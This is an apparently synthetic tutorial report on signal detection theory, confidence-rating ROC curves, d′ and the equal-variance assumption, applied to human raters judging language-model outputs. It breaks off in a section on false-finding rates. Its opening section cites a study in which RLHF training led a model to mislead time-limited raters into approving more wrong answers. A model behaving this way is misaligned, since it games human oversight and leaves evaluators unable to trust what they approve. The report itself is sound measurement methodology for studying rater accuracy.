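# Confidence-rating ROC curves and the equal-variance assumption in studies of rater accuracy

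## How signal detection theory describes a rater judging model outputs

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people choose between two possibilities on imperfect evidence. It separates how well a person can tell the possibilities apart from how readily they give one answer rather than the other, whereas a simple score combines the two. Psychologists have used it to study how people detect faint tones and recognize words from memory, and radiologists have used it to study how people read X-rays. It also applies to a rater deciding whether a language model's answer is correct. If the rater also reports their confidence ("75% sure this is correct"), a researcher can use the reports to plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the trade-off between approving correct answers and approving incorrect ones.

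Signal detection theory came from engineering. According to *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, radar developers used it between 1938 and 1945 to distinguish enemy aircraft from random electrical noise. Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision in 1954. In a 1958 report on recognition memory, James Egan showed that graded confidence ratings could be used to plot the whole ROC curve. David Green and Swets published the standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966 (psychophysics is the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli). Most tests of the theory still come from research on memory, perception and reasoning. There is little direct evidence from people rating AI outputs, and conclusions about these raters often rely on the older research.

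Such raters matter because developers use their judgments to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first judge a collection of outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgments, and adjust the language model until its outputs get high scores from the reward model. They use human approval as a proxy for correctness, which is too expensive to establish for every output. So wherever raters approve wrong answers, training can push the language model towards answers that merely look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. In one of their set-ups, the raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65.1% after it, although the model had barely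 improved at the task. These percentages alone don't show whether the raters had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more willing to approve answers.

### Hits and false alarms

Take one rater and 200 outputs, half of them correct. Each output has a gold label, a reference verdict from some source more reliable than the rater. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues relied on three to five people working without a time limit; for computer programs, they used a battery of unit tests, 34 per problem on average. Suppose the rater's decisions come out like this:

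| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 correct outputs | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) |
| 100 incorrect outputs | 40 (false alarms) | 60 (correct rejections) |

Each row of the table must add up to 100, so two numbers are enough to fill it in. The hit rate H is the share of correct outputs that the rater approves, here 0.80. The false-alarm rate F is the share of incorrect outputs that the rater approves, here 0.40. AI papers usually call F the human false positive rate.

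This report treats a correct output as the signal, so approving a correct output is a hit and approving an incorrect one is a false alarm. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same convention for people deciding whether to follow an AI system's recommendation. Other researchers see the rater as an inspector looking for faults, so they treat an error as the signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, frame human oversight this way, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, do the same for language models that audit other language models.

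Converting between the two conventions is simple but easy to forget. Under the error-as-signal convention, the hit rate is 1 − F and the false-alarm rate is 1 − H, so the rater in the table would have a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. On the ROC graph, the axes swap and both reverse direction. When both rates are on a normal-score scale, the slope of the curve becomes its reciprocal, so a slope of 0.8 under one convention is a slope of 1.25 under the other.

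### Evidence strength and the criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each output leaves the rater with an overall impression of how correct it seems, and that a single number, the evidence strength, can represent that impression. Landy's handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates the idea with a foggy street, where footsteps, a vague outline and a trace of perfume add up to more or less evidence that someone is approaching. For a rater of model outputs, the evidence might come from a quotation that matches the passage or a program that runs on the first try.

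Evidence strength varies between outputs, since some correct answers read badly and some wrong ones read very well. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. In the theory's terms, those defective outputs had high evidence strength.

The simplest version of the theory is the equal-variance model. It has three parts:

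- evidence strength for correct outputs follows a normal distribution (the bell curve);
- evidence strength for incorrect outputs follows another normal distribution with a lower mean and the same spread;
- the rater approves an output when its evidence strength exceeds a fixed level, the criterion.

The rater makes mistakes because the two bell curves overlap. The hit rate is the portion of the correct-output curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the portion of the incorrect-output curve above it. A rater who lowers the criterion approves more outputs, both correct and incorrect. This leniency shift does not change sensitivity, which is the distance between the two curves.

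Raters can have good reasons to move the criterion, so a lenient rater is not necessarily careless. If nearly all outputs are correct, a doubtful-looking one is probably correct too, and approving it is reasonable. If a missed error would do serious harm, a rater should demand more evidence before approving. Landy notes that people in experiments typically shift their criterion in the right direction when base rates or payoffs change, but by less than is optimal.

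### Computing d′ and c

Two formulas recover the distance between the curves and the position of the criterion from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area below it. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The index d′ ("d-prime") measures sensitivity as the distance between the means of the two distributions, in units of their common standard deviation. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell correct from incorrect outputs. The index c is the criterion's signed distance from the midpoint between the two means, negative for a lenient rater and positive for a strict one.

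For the rater in the table, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.40) = −0.25, so d′ = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 and c = −½ (0.84 − 0.25), or about −0.29. The means are a little more than one standard deviation apart, and the rater leans towards approval.

Landy measures c from the mean of the noise distribution (here, the incorrect outputs) rather than from the midpoint between the two distributions, so the same behaviour gives a different value of c. If errors are treated as the signal, d′ is unchanged but c reverses its sign. Because z has no finite value at 0 or 1, the formula fails for a rater who approves every correct output. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each of the four cells of the table before computing the rates.

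The midpoint version of c also makes the effect of base rates easy to work out. With equal payoffs for the two kinds of correct decision and equal penalties for the two kinds of mistake, the criterion that yields the most correct decisions is

c = (1/d′) · ln(share of incorrect outputs / share of correct outputs)

When there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, the logarithm is 0, so the best criterion is also 0. If 80% of the outputs are correct, the best criterion for this rater is ln(0.25)/1.09, or about −1.27, which is far more lenient than the rater's actual criterion.

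### Why accuracy and false alarms are not enough

Suppose the same rater judges outputs from a differently trained model and the results change. The table below compares the starting point with three invented outcomes. Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the gold labels, assuming correct and incorrect outputs are equally common.

| | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
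| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Leniency shift | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.09 | −0.93 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| More convincing errors | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 | −0.61 |

Accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64 in both the leniency shift and the loss of sensitivity. Under the equal-variance model, the lenient rater still discriminates exactly as well as before and could recover the lost accuracy by being stricter, which would not work for the rater who has lost sensitivity.

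The false-alarm rate is no better a guide. It rises from 0.40 to 0.65 in both the leniency shift and the bottom row, and only the hit rate distinguishes the two. In the bottom row, the rater approves correct outputs as often as before, but the incorrect outputs have become more persuasive, so their distribution has moved closer to that of the correct ones. This shifts the midpoint between the two distributions, so c changes even though the rater's standard has not moved relative to the correct outputs. A more negative c is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a rater has relaxed their standards.

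Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends on the proportion of outputs that are correct. If 80% of the outputs were correct, the leniency shift would raise accuracy from 0.76 to 0.81. Training may well change how often a model is right, so accuracy can differ before and after training even when H and F stay the same.

Real data show the same ambiguity. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested language models on deciding whether a request called for a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on requests that needed the tool and requests that did not). Yet Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most requests, including many that did not need it.

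Chen and colleagues gave five language models recommendations to audit, some with a long account of the checks supposedly behind them. Accuracy was 0.80 without an account and 0.70 with the most elaborate one. Under this report's convention, the hit rate fell from 0.61 to 0.40 while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68, so the auditors became stricter but discriminated no worse. The small rise in d′ deserves little weight because the auditors caught nearly every planted error, and d′ then depends heavily on the correction used for rates of 0 and 1.

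Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets in which people received advice from an AI system. When the advice contradicted a person's own view, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so these people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and were also reluctant to accept it. The calculation includes only cases where the person had already reached the opposite answer, which partly explains the reluctance.

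### The ROC curve

Hold the two bell curves still and slide the criterion from strict to lenient. At each position the model gives one false-alarm rate and one hit rate:

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)  and  H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a normal score back into a proportion. The ROC curve is the path of these points on a graph with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. For a rater with d′ = 1.09, a strict criterion of c = +0.50 gives F = 0.15 and H = 0.52. A neutral criterion gives 0.29 and 0.71. At c = −0.29 the path passes through the original rater's 0.40 and 0.80, and at c = −0.93 it reaches the 0.65 and 0.93 of the leniency shift. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the rater approves nothing, and ends in the top right, where the rater approves everything.

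A rater who becomes more or less lenient moves along the same curve, while a change in sensitivity puts the rater on a different one. As sensitivity increases, the curve bends towards the top left corner, where the rater would approve every correct output and no incorrect ones. At d′ = 0, the curve is the diagonal, and H equals F at every criterion.

This analysis assumes that the curve has the shape given by the equal-variance model, which a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot test. Exactly one equal-variance curve passes through that point, but so do any number of curves from models with unequal variances or non-normal distributions. These curves differ at other criteria, so telling which one the rater is on requires more points. An experimenter can collect them by asking raters to be strict in one session and lenient in the next, or can get several at once from the confidence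 ratings of a single session.

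## Building the curve from confidence ratings

Suppose raters judge 2,000 outputs from one version of a model, Condition A. Half of the outputs are correct. Instead of approving or rejecting each output, the raters place it on a six-point scale from 1 ("surely wrong") to 6 ("surely correct"). The invented counts look like this:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 incorrect outputs | 212 | 248 | 231 | 150 | 104 | 55 |
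| 1,000 correct outputs | 75 | 115 | 155 | 155 | 184 | 316 |

A researcher can turn these ratings into verdicts by choosing a cutoff and counting every rating at or above it as an approval. If only a 6 counts, the raters approve 316 correct outputs and 55 incorrect ones, so H = 0.316 and F = 0.055. If a 5 counts too, another 184 correct and 104 incorrect outputs join them, giving H = 0.500 and F = 0.159. Adding one rating at a time from the top in this way (cumulation) produces the whole set of points:

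| Ratings that count as approval | F | H | z(F) | z(H) | z(H) − z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.055 | 0.316 | −1.60 | −0.48 | 1.12 |
| 5–6 | 0.159 | 0.500 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–6 | 0.309 | 0.655 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3–6 | 0.540 | 0.810 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 2–6 | 0.788 | 0.925 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.64 |

Six ratings give five points because the sixth cutoff, which counts every rating as an approval, always puts H and F at 1. In general, k ratings give k − 1 points, one for each boundary between neighbouring ratings. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, start from the lenient end instead and get the same points in reverse order.

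Cumulating the ratings assumes that they show how raters would have answered under a different instruction. *An efficient non-parametric analysis of recognition memory* describes this assumption for an experiment in which people study some words and then rate whether each test word is "old" (studied) or "new", with +3 as the most confident "old". It assumes that a person who had set the criterion for "old" between +2 and +3 would have called the same share of words "old" as they rated +3. In signal detection terms, a rater using Condition A's scale holds five criteria at once, and each rating shows which of them the strength of the evidence has passed.

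The right-hand column of the table gives the d′ calculated from each cutoff alone. Under the equal-variance model, these values should differ only by sampling error. They nearly agree in a textbook memory example used in *Rating Experiment* (Tan and Pizlo, 2005), where four cutoffs give values between 0.88 and 0.91 and the most lenient gives 1.05. In Condition A they fall steadily from 1.12 to 0.64, although the raters and outputs are the same. The 316 correct outputs rated 6 count towards every hit rate in the table, so the five points are not independent measurements, and ordinary regression through them gives the wrong error bars.

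### Combining a verdict with a confidence rating

In some studies, raters give a verdict and then rate their confidence in it. The researcher combines the two into a single scale by giving the confidence rating a plus sign if the rater approved and a minus sign if the rater rejected. With three levels of confidence, the scale runs −3, −2, −1, +1, +2, +3, and relabelling these values 1 to 6 gives a table like Condition A's.

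*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) builds the curve from language models' confidence ratings. The models decided whether a word came from the user or from their own earlier output, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Multiplying the rating by +1 for "internal" (the model's own output) and by −1 for "external" (the user) gives a twelve-step scale.

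Leaving out the sign is an easy mistake with a large effect on the curve. In Condition A, unsigned confidence would give the same rank to the 212 incorrect outputs that raters firmly rejected and the 316 correct outputs that they firmly approved. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random correct output ranks above a random incorrect one, would drop from 0.73 to 0.56.

With percentages, the conversion depends on the question. Answers to "How likely is this output to be correct?" are already on one scale from 0 to 100. Answers to "How sure are you of your verdict?" need converting, because a rater who rejects an output with 90% confidence is giving it a 10% chance of being correct. Answers below 50% to the second question make little sense because, as Maniscalco and Lau (2014) point out in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, someone choosing between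 two options should always think the chosen one more likely to be right. A researcher who finds many such answers should suspect that some raters misread the question.

### Type 1 and type 2 curves

The curve described so far is a type 1 curve, which shows how well the ratings separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. A type 2 curve shows how well raters' confidence separates their own right verdicts from their wrong ones. Both curves use the terms "hit" and "false alarm", but with different meanings. A type 2 hit is a confident verdict that was right, whether the rater accepted or rejected the output, and a type 2 false alarm is a confident verdict that was wrong.

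The same Condition A ratings produce both curves. Take 4 to 6 as approval and 1 to 3 as rejection, and treat the distance from the middle of the scale as confidence:

| Confidence | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High (1 or 6) | 528 | 130 |
| Medium (2 or 5) | 432 | 219 |
| Low (3 or 4) | 386 | 305 |
| Total | 1,346 | 654 |

Raters were highly confident in 39% of their right verdicts and 20% of their wrong ones. Including medium confidence raises those shares to 71% and 53%. So the type 2 curve has two points, (0.20, 0.39) and (0.53, 0.71), and the area under it is 0.62 rather than 0.73. A researcher who mistook the type 2 rates at high confidence for ordinary hit and false-alarm rates would get a d′ of 0.57 instead of the 0.90 computed from the verdicts.

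That 0.57 is not a sound measure of confidence either. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) explain in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* that evidence strength is not normally distributed for right and wrong verdicts, even if it is for correct and incorrect outputs. A d′ computed from type 2 rates therefore changes with the rater's criteria. They also found that type 2 curves depend on the verdict criterion. Maniscalco and Lau give an example with d′ = 2 and an unbiased verdict criterion. When the confidence criteria are symmetric around the verdict criterion, the observer is highly confident in 59% of right verdicts and 14% of wrong ones. Asymmetric confidence criteria leave the 14% unchanged but lower the 59% to 54%, although every verdict is the same.

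Sensitivity and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can move in opposite directions. When Ranjan and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B feedback on its answers in the shorter version of their memory test, its average d′ rose from 2.01 to 2.28, while its type 2 area fell to 0.34, below the chance level of 0.5. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low area to different confidence levels for the two kinds of word, although on its own it would suggest that the model was surest when it was wrong. Among words that came from the user, feedback made confidence a better guide to correctness.

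Splitting Condition A by verdict shows a similar unevenness. Raters were highly confident in 48% of correct approvals and 18% of incorrect ones, compared with 31% of correct rejections and 22% of incorrect ones, so confidence is a much weaker guide to whether a rejection was right. This pattern has at least two possible explanations. The spread of evidence strength may differ between correct and incorrect outputs, or the spreads may be equal and raters may be worse at judging their own confidence after one verdict than after the other. Maniscalco and Lau simulated data from each kind of model and found that the other kind could fit the data well.

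For this reason they consider it arguably better to compute d′ and c from the verdict alone, since every other point on a rating curve also reflects how well people report confidence. In one of their simulations with d′ = 2, they added noise to the evidence behind the confidence ratings, with a standard deviation equal to that of the evidence itself. The ratings then looked like those of an observer with a d′ of 1.07. An interface that asks for confidence some time after the verdict, when the rater has partly forgotten the output, could plausibly have a similar effect. However, a d′ computed from the verdict alone depends on the equal-variance assumption and provides no way to test it.

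### Designing the scale

Checking whether the z scores form a straight line takes at least three points, and therefore four ratings, because any two points lie on a line. With six ratings, there are still enough points if one category goes unused. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein use a six-point scale as their example in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, and describe confidence ratings as the most common way to get ROC data in memory research. Finer scales spread the same judgments over more cells, so on a 100-point scale Condition A would average only ten outputs per cell in each class. But a researcher can merge fine categories afterwards and can't split coarse ones, which is an argument for erring toward a finer scale.

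An even number of ratings makes raters choose between the "wrong" and "correct" sides of the scale, so the middle boundary can also serve as the yes/no cutoff. A midpoint or "not sure" option works for the ROC curve as long as it stays between the "wrong" and "correct" ratings, but a single d′ then depends on how those answers are counted. Suppose Condition A's raters had answered "not sure" wherever they gave a 3 or a 4. Counting those answers as rejections would give a d′ of 1.00, and counting them as approvals would give 0.78. Dropping them would give 1.25, because that removes the hardest cases.

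In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people labelled each teammate "AI", "Human" or "Not sure" after a group chat. They called 217 of the 685 AI teammates AI and were unsure about 110. They called 245 of the 887 human teammates AI and were unsure about 147. Yan and colleagues write that they did not force the unsure answers into either category, but their hit rate of 0.317 is 217 divided by all 685, which in effect counts "Not sure" as "Human". That gives a d′ of 0.12. Dropping the unsure answers also gives 0.12, and counting them as "AI" gives 0.09. How the unsure answers are counted hardly matters here because people were so close to guessing.

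The ROC curve depends only on the order of the ratings, so percentages and verbal labels work equally well. A rater who says 90%, 80% and 70% where another says 60%, 40% and 20% produces the same points. Percentages also allow a separate check of calibration, which is whether about 75% of the outputs rated 75% are correct, but a badly calibrated rater can still have an excellent ROC curve.

Pooling ratings from people who interpret a label such as "probably correct" differently can make them seem less sensitive than they are. Suppose two raters both have d′ = 1.09, but "probably correct" marks a strict criterion for one (F = 0.15, H = 0.52) and a lenient one for the other (F = 0.65, H = 0.93). Their pooled rates are F = 0.40 and H ≈ 0.72, which give a d′ of only 0.85. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and similar criteria.

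A quality score is a poor substitute for a rating of confidence in correctness. Raters who score "overall quality" from 1 to 6 will rightly take points off a correct answer for being curt or badly organised. Suppose half of the 316 correct outputs at the top of Condition A's scale are curt, and the raters give them a 4 for quality while remaining certain that they are correct. The two strictest hit rates fall from 0.316 to 0.158 and from 0.500 to 0.342, and the area under the curve falls from 0.73 to 0.69, even though the raters know as much about correctness as before. A change in the model's style between training conditions could also move this curve, even if nothing else changed.

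### Payment rules

Bonuses can discourage raters from reporting their true confidence. Suppose a rater thinks an output has a 70% chance of being correct, and the bonus in dollars equals the probability the rater gave to the true answer. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = $0.58 on average, while reporting 100% earns $0.70. Exaggerating pays more at every level of belief except 50%, so raters who understand the rule will use only the two ends of the scale.

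A quadratic rule removes the incentive. Let q be the reported probability and let the truth be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The bonus is 1 − (truth − q)². If the rater's real belief is p, the expected bonus is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest at q = p. In the example, an honest 70% earns $0.79 on average and an exaggerated 100% still earns $0.70.

"Not sure" options need the same care, because payment rules affect how often raters choose them. If a right verdict earns a dollar, a wrong one costs a dollar and "not sure" pays nothing, a verdict is worth 2p − 1 dollars on average, where p is now the rater's confidence in the verdict. This is positive whenever confidence is above 50%, so "not sure" is almost never worth choosing. If the penalty is three dollars, a verdict has a positive average payoff only above 75% confidence, which moves a large part of the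 scale into the middle category. Such payment rules reduce the number of points on the curve and can leave cells empty, but they don't necessarily distort the remaining points, provided raters still rank the outputs in the same order.

### Empty cells and unused ratings

Empty cells are common in individual raters' data, though rare in pooled data. If a rater has the same rating probabilities as Condition A but sees only 20 correct and 20 incorrect outputs, there is about a one in three chance that none of the incorrect outputs gets a 6. In that case, F is 0 at the strictest cutoff and z(F) is minus infinity.

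The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to all four cells and can be applied at each cutoff. If the rater gave a 6 to six of the correct outputs, H becomes 6.5/21 = 0.31 and F becomes 0.5/21 = 0.024, for a d′ of 1.48. The older 1/(2N) rule replaces only rates of 0 and 1, with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N) respectively, where N is the number of outputs behind the rate, giving a d′ of 1.44 here. Both values are well above the 1.12 that Condition A gives at this cutoff, because no formula can recover the false alarms that the rater happened not to make.

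In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, Hautus (1995) compared the two rules by simulating 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of d′, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule usually came closer to the true d′ and always underestimated it on average, while the 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate it. The errors were largest for lenient observers. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.95 and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 trials, it averaged 3.12, compared with 2.98 for the log-linear rule.

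These results are a good reason to prefer the log-linear rule, but they don't settle the question. *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task* later compared a wider family of corrections by mean squared error, which counts random scatter as well as bias, and found that a "1/N" rule and an adaptive version of the log-linear rule did best. Researchers also differ over when to apply the log-linear rule. Its advocates apply it to all the data, whereas Yan and colleagues used it only for rates of 0 or 1. For Condition A it makes no practical difference, since 55.5/1,001 still rounds to 0.055.

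A correction can also hide a ceiling effect. In the easier of Ranjan and colleagues' two experiments, every model recognized all of its own words. The log-linear correction set every model's hit rate to about 0.997, so differences in d′ came only from the false-alarm rate. Ranjan and colleagues warn against interpreting those differences as differences in sensitivity.

Hautus recommends avoiding corrections where possible, partly because small cell counts make tests of model fit reject the model too often. Merging neighbouring ratings can remove the need for a correction. For the rater with 20 outputs per class, treating 5 and 6 as one category removes the infinite point and leaves four points that need no correction. The same merger has to apply to correct and incorrect outputs, and it should apply to all raters or conditions being compared. The drawback is losing the strictest point, which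 lies far out on the curve and provides a lot of information about its shape.

Merging ratings does not help when raters use only the ends of the scale. If Condition A's raters had answered 1 for everything they doubted and 6 for everything they leaned towards, the data would reduce to the single point (0.309, 0.655). Straight lines from that point to the corners enclose an area of 0.67 instead of 0.73, so the raters would appear less accurate only because of how they used the scale. Researchers need to prevent this before they collect the ratings. Hautus describes a practice phase in which the experimenter guides people to adjust their criteria until they use every rating, though not equally often.

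### Rating curves against payoff and base-rate curves

An experimenter can also trace the curve with yes/no verdicts by changing the payoffs or the share of correct outputs between sessions. This avoids the assumption that a rater can hold five criteria at once. But each session yields only one point, so matching Condition A's five points would take five sessions.

The points may also bunch together, because people usually move their criterion less than they should. When the share of correct outputs rises from 20% to 80%, the rater with d′ = 1.09 from the earlier examples should move c from +1.27 to −1.27, which would raise F from 0.03 to 0.77. If the rater moves c only half as far, F ranges from 0.12 to 0.54, and there are no points near the ends of the curve.

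The two kinds of curve might be expected to differ because they depend on different assumptions. The yes/no curve requires sensitivity to stay constant across sessions, but a rater facing a heavy fine for approving errors may well read more carefully. The rating curve requires the criteria to stay fixed. If a criterion varies from one output to the next with a standard deviation half that of the evidence, a true d′ of 1.09 is measured as 0.97. Some listening experiments suggest that the criteria for grading a "no" vary more than those for grading a "yes", which would distort one end of the curve more than the other.

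Memory research suggests that the choice of method can affect the curve. Researchers got substantially different results when they built curves from a single set of recognition data using confidence ratings, response times and word frequency. In *The influence of averaging and noisy decision strategies on the recognition memory ROC*, Malmberg and Xu examine averaging across people and noisy decisions as influences on the curve. They also discuss a 2004 report by Rotello, Macmillan and Reeder that the zROCs from confidence ratings and "remember–know" judgments had different slopes, although many memory models predict that the two methods will give the same curve. In remember–know judgments, people say whether they recollect seeing a word or just know that they did. Neither comparison included curves built by varying payoffs or base rates, so both give only indirect evidence about whether rating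 curves match those curves.

For raters of AI outputs, an easier check than five sessions is to collect both yes/no decisions and confidence ratings from the same people. *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study* (2008) used this design with nine radiologists and 155 mammogram examinations. Each radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests and also rated the examination on a nearly continuous scale. Each rater's yes/no decisions give one ROC point. If that point lies far from the rater's own rating curve, the ratings are a poor guide to what the rater would approve in practice.

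## What d′ assumes, and what goes wrong when the spreads differ

The counts in Condition A come from an unequal-variance model. Evidence strength has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for incorrect outputs, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.25 for correct ones. The five cutoffs are 1.6, 1.0, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.8. Both distributions stay the same at every cutoff, so sensitivity does too, but d′ falls from 1.12 at the strictest cutoff to 0.64 at the most lenient.

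A little algebra explains the drift. With the criterion at k, z(F) = −k and z(H) = (1 − k)/1.25, so

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.8 + 0.2k

Lowering the criterion by one unit raises z(F) by 1 but raises z(H) by only 0.8, because the correct outputs are more spread out and fewer of them lie in any given stretch of the scale. Each unit of leniency therefore takes 0.2 off d′. More generally, let s be the spread for incorrect outputs divided by the spread for correct ones, and let m be the distance between the two means, with m and k both in units of the incorrect spread. Then

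d′ = s·m + (1 − s)·k

If s is 1, the second term is zero and d′ equals m wherever the criterion lies. For any other value of s, d′ depends partly on the criterion. The points on a graph of z(H) against z(F), called a zROC, form a line with slope s. In Condition A the slope is 0.8.

### A leniency shift that looks like a loss of sensitivity

Suppose the same raters judge outputs from a differently trained version of the model, Condition B. The two distributions of evidence strength are exactly as before, but the raters have lowered every criterion by 0.8:

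| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 incorrect outputs | 55 | 129 | 198 | 197 | 209 | 212 |
| 1,000 correct outputs | 19 | 45 | 85 | 112 | 175 | 564 |

If a rating of 4 or more counts as approval, the two conditions compare like this:

| | F | H | Accuracy | H − F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Condition B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

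Training doubled the false-alarm rate but did not make raters worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. The confidence ratings show this because the points from both conditions lie on a single curve, and d_a, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads, is 0.88 at all ten cutoffs. A researcher with only yes/no verdicts would correctly report the rise in false alarms but wrongly conclude that training had made raters less able to tell the outputs apart.

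The false conclusion that there was a loss depends on a small difference in the hit rate. If the spreads were equal and d′ had stayed at 0.90, a false-alarm rate of 0.618 would correspond to a hit rate of 0.885. The raters' actual hit rate is 0.851, a difference of 34 in every thousand correct outputs.

More data would make that conclusion look more secure. With 1,000 independent judgments of each kind of output per condition, the standard error of the difference in d′ is about 0.09, so the drop of 0.16 falls just short of statistical significance. With 4,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.04 and the drop is highly significant. Even when the spreads are equal, d′ can be badly off with 16 outputs of each kind, but that error is almost gone with 256. The error from unequal spreads remains however large the sample, because d′ converges to the wrong value.

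### Errors in the other direction

When raters become stricter, d′ errs in the opposite direction. If Condition B came first and Condition A second, d′ would rise from 0.74 to 0.90, and training would seem to have made the raters more discerning.

d′ can also stay the same when accuracy falls. Suppose raters start in Condition B, and the next version of the model makes errors that are harder to spot, so that the distance between the means falls from 1.0 to 0.8. If the raters also go back to Condition A's stricter criteria, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.31 and the hit rate to 0.59, so d′ is still 0.74. d′ is most misleading near the ends of the curve. With a slope of 0.8, a rater with F = 0.10 and H = 0.20 has the same d′ (0.44) as a rater with F = 0.80 and H = 0.90, but d_a is 0.20 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

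The direction of the error also depends on which outputs have the wider spread. If incorrect outputs had a standard deviation of 1.25 and correct ones a standard deviation of 1, Condition B's leniency shift would raise d′ from 0.90 to 1.06. In word-recognition experiments, studied words usually have the wider spread, probably because people remember some better than others. There is no good reason to expect the same pattern for model outputs. Errors range from glaring to nearly invisible, so incorrect outputs could easily have the wider spread.

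We can roughly estimate the likely size of the problem from the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which the false-alarm rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. If leniency alone had caused that rise, the criterion would have moved by about 0.62 standard deviations. This shift would lower d′ by 0.12 if the slope were 0.8, and raise it by 0.15 if the slope were 1.25. Errors of this size would matter little if sensitivity had fallen sharply, but they could account for all of a modest change in d′.

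### What accuracy and H − F assume

Every single-number index implies an ROC curve, which consists of all the points where the index has the same value. For H − F, also called corrected recognition or hits corrected for guessing, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1. Accuracy implies the same line when correct and incorrect outputs are equally common, since it then equals ½(1 + H − F). The line is right if evidence strength has a rectangular distribution, with every value in a certain range equally likely, or under some threshold models, in which raters either guess or detect whether the answer is correct.

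If the distributions are normal, the curve bends and H − F changes along it. From the strictest cutoff to the most lenient, Condition A gives 0.26, 0.34, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.14. Unlike d′, H − F would drift even with equal spreads. It also makes the overstated difference between Conditions A and B look more certain than d′ does. With 1,000 outputs of each kind, the drop of 0.11 in H − F is about four standard errors.

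H − F can mislead even if no criterion moves. Suppose extra checking time raises d′ from 1 to 2 for novice raters and from 2 to 3 for experts, and both groups are unbiased throughout. Under the equal-variance model, H − F rises from 0.38 to 0.68 for the novices and from 0.68 to 0.87 for the experts. A researcher using H − F would conclude that novices gained much more from the extra time, while one using d′ would find equal gains. They couldn't tell from the four pairs of rates which of them is right, because the answer depends on the shape of the ROC curve.

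Some researchers try to avoid such assumptions by using A′, a formula that estimates the area under the curve from a single pair of rates. Levi and colleagues note that A′ implies either logistic distributions (which resemble normal ones) or rectangular ones, depending on how sensitive the person is, even though it has a reputation for being assumption-free.

### How often the mistake produces a false finding

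Rotello, Masson and Verde, in *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* (2008), simulated experiments comparing two conditions with the same sensitivity but different criteria. They used t tests to see how often a given index would show a spurious difference between the conditions. By convention, researchers accept a spurious difference in 5% of such experiments, but the rate was often far higher for d′, A′, percent correct and a rank-based index called gamma. The indices had similar power to detect real differences, so a badly matched index had no advantage in power to offset its errors.

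Levi and colleagues repeated these simulations on a larger scale and added d_a, running 10,000 experiments for each of 1,476 combinations of settings. Every simulated participant had the same evidence in both conditions. Only the criteria differed, by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 standard deviations when the distributions were normal, so any consistent difference between conditions had to come from the index.

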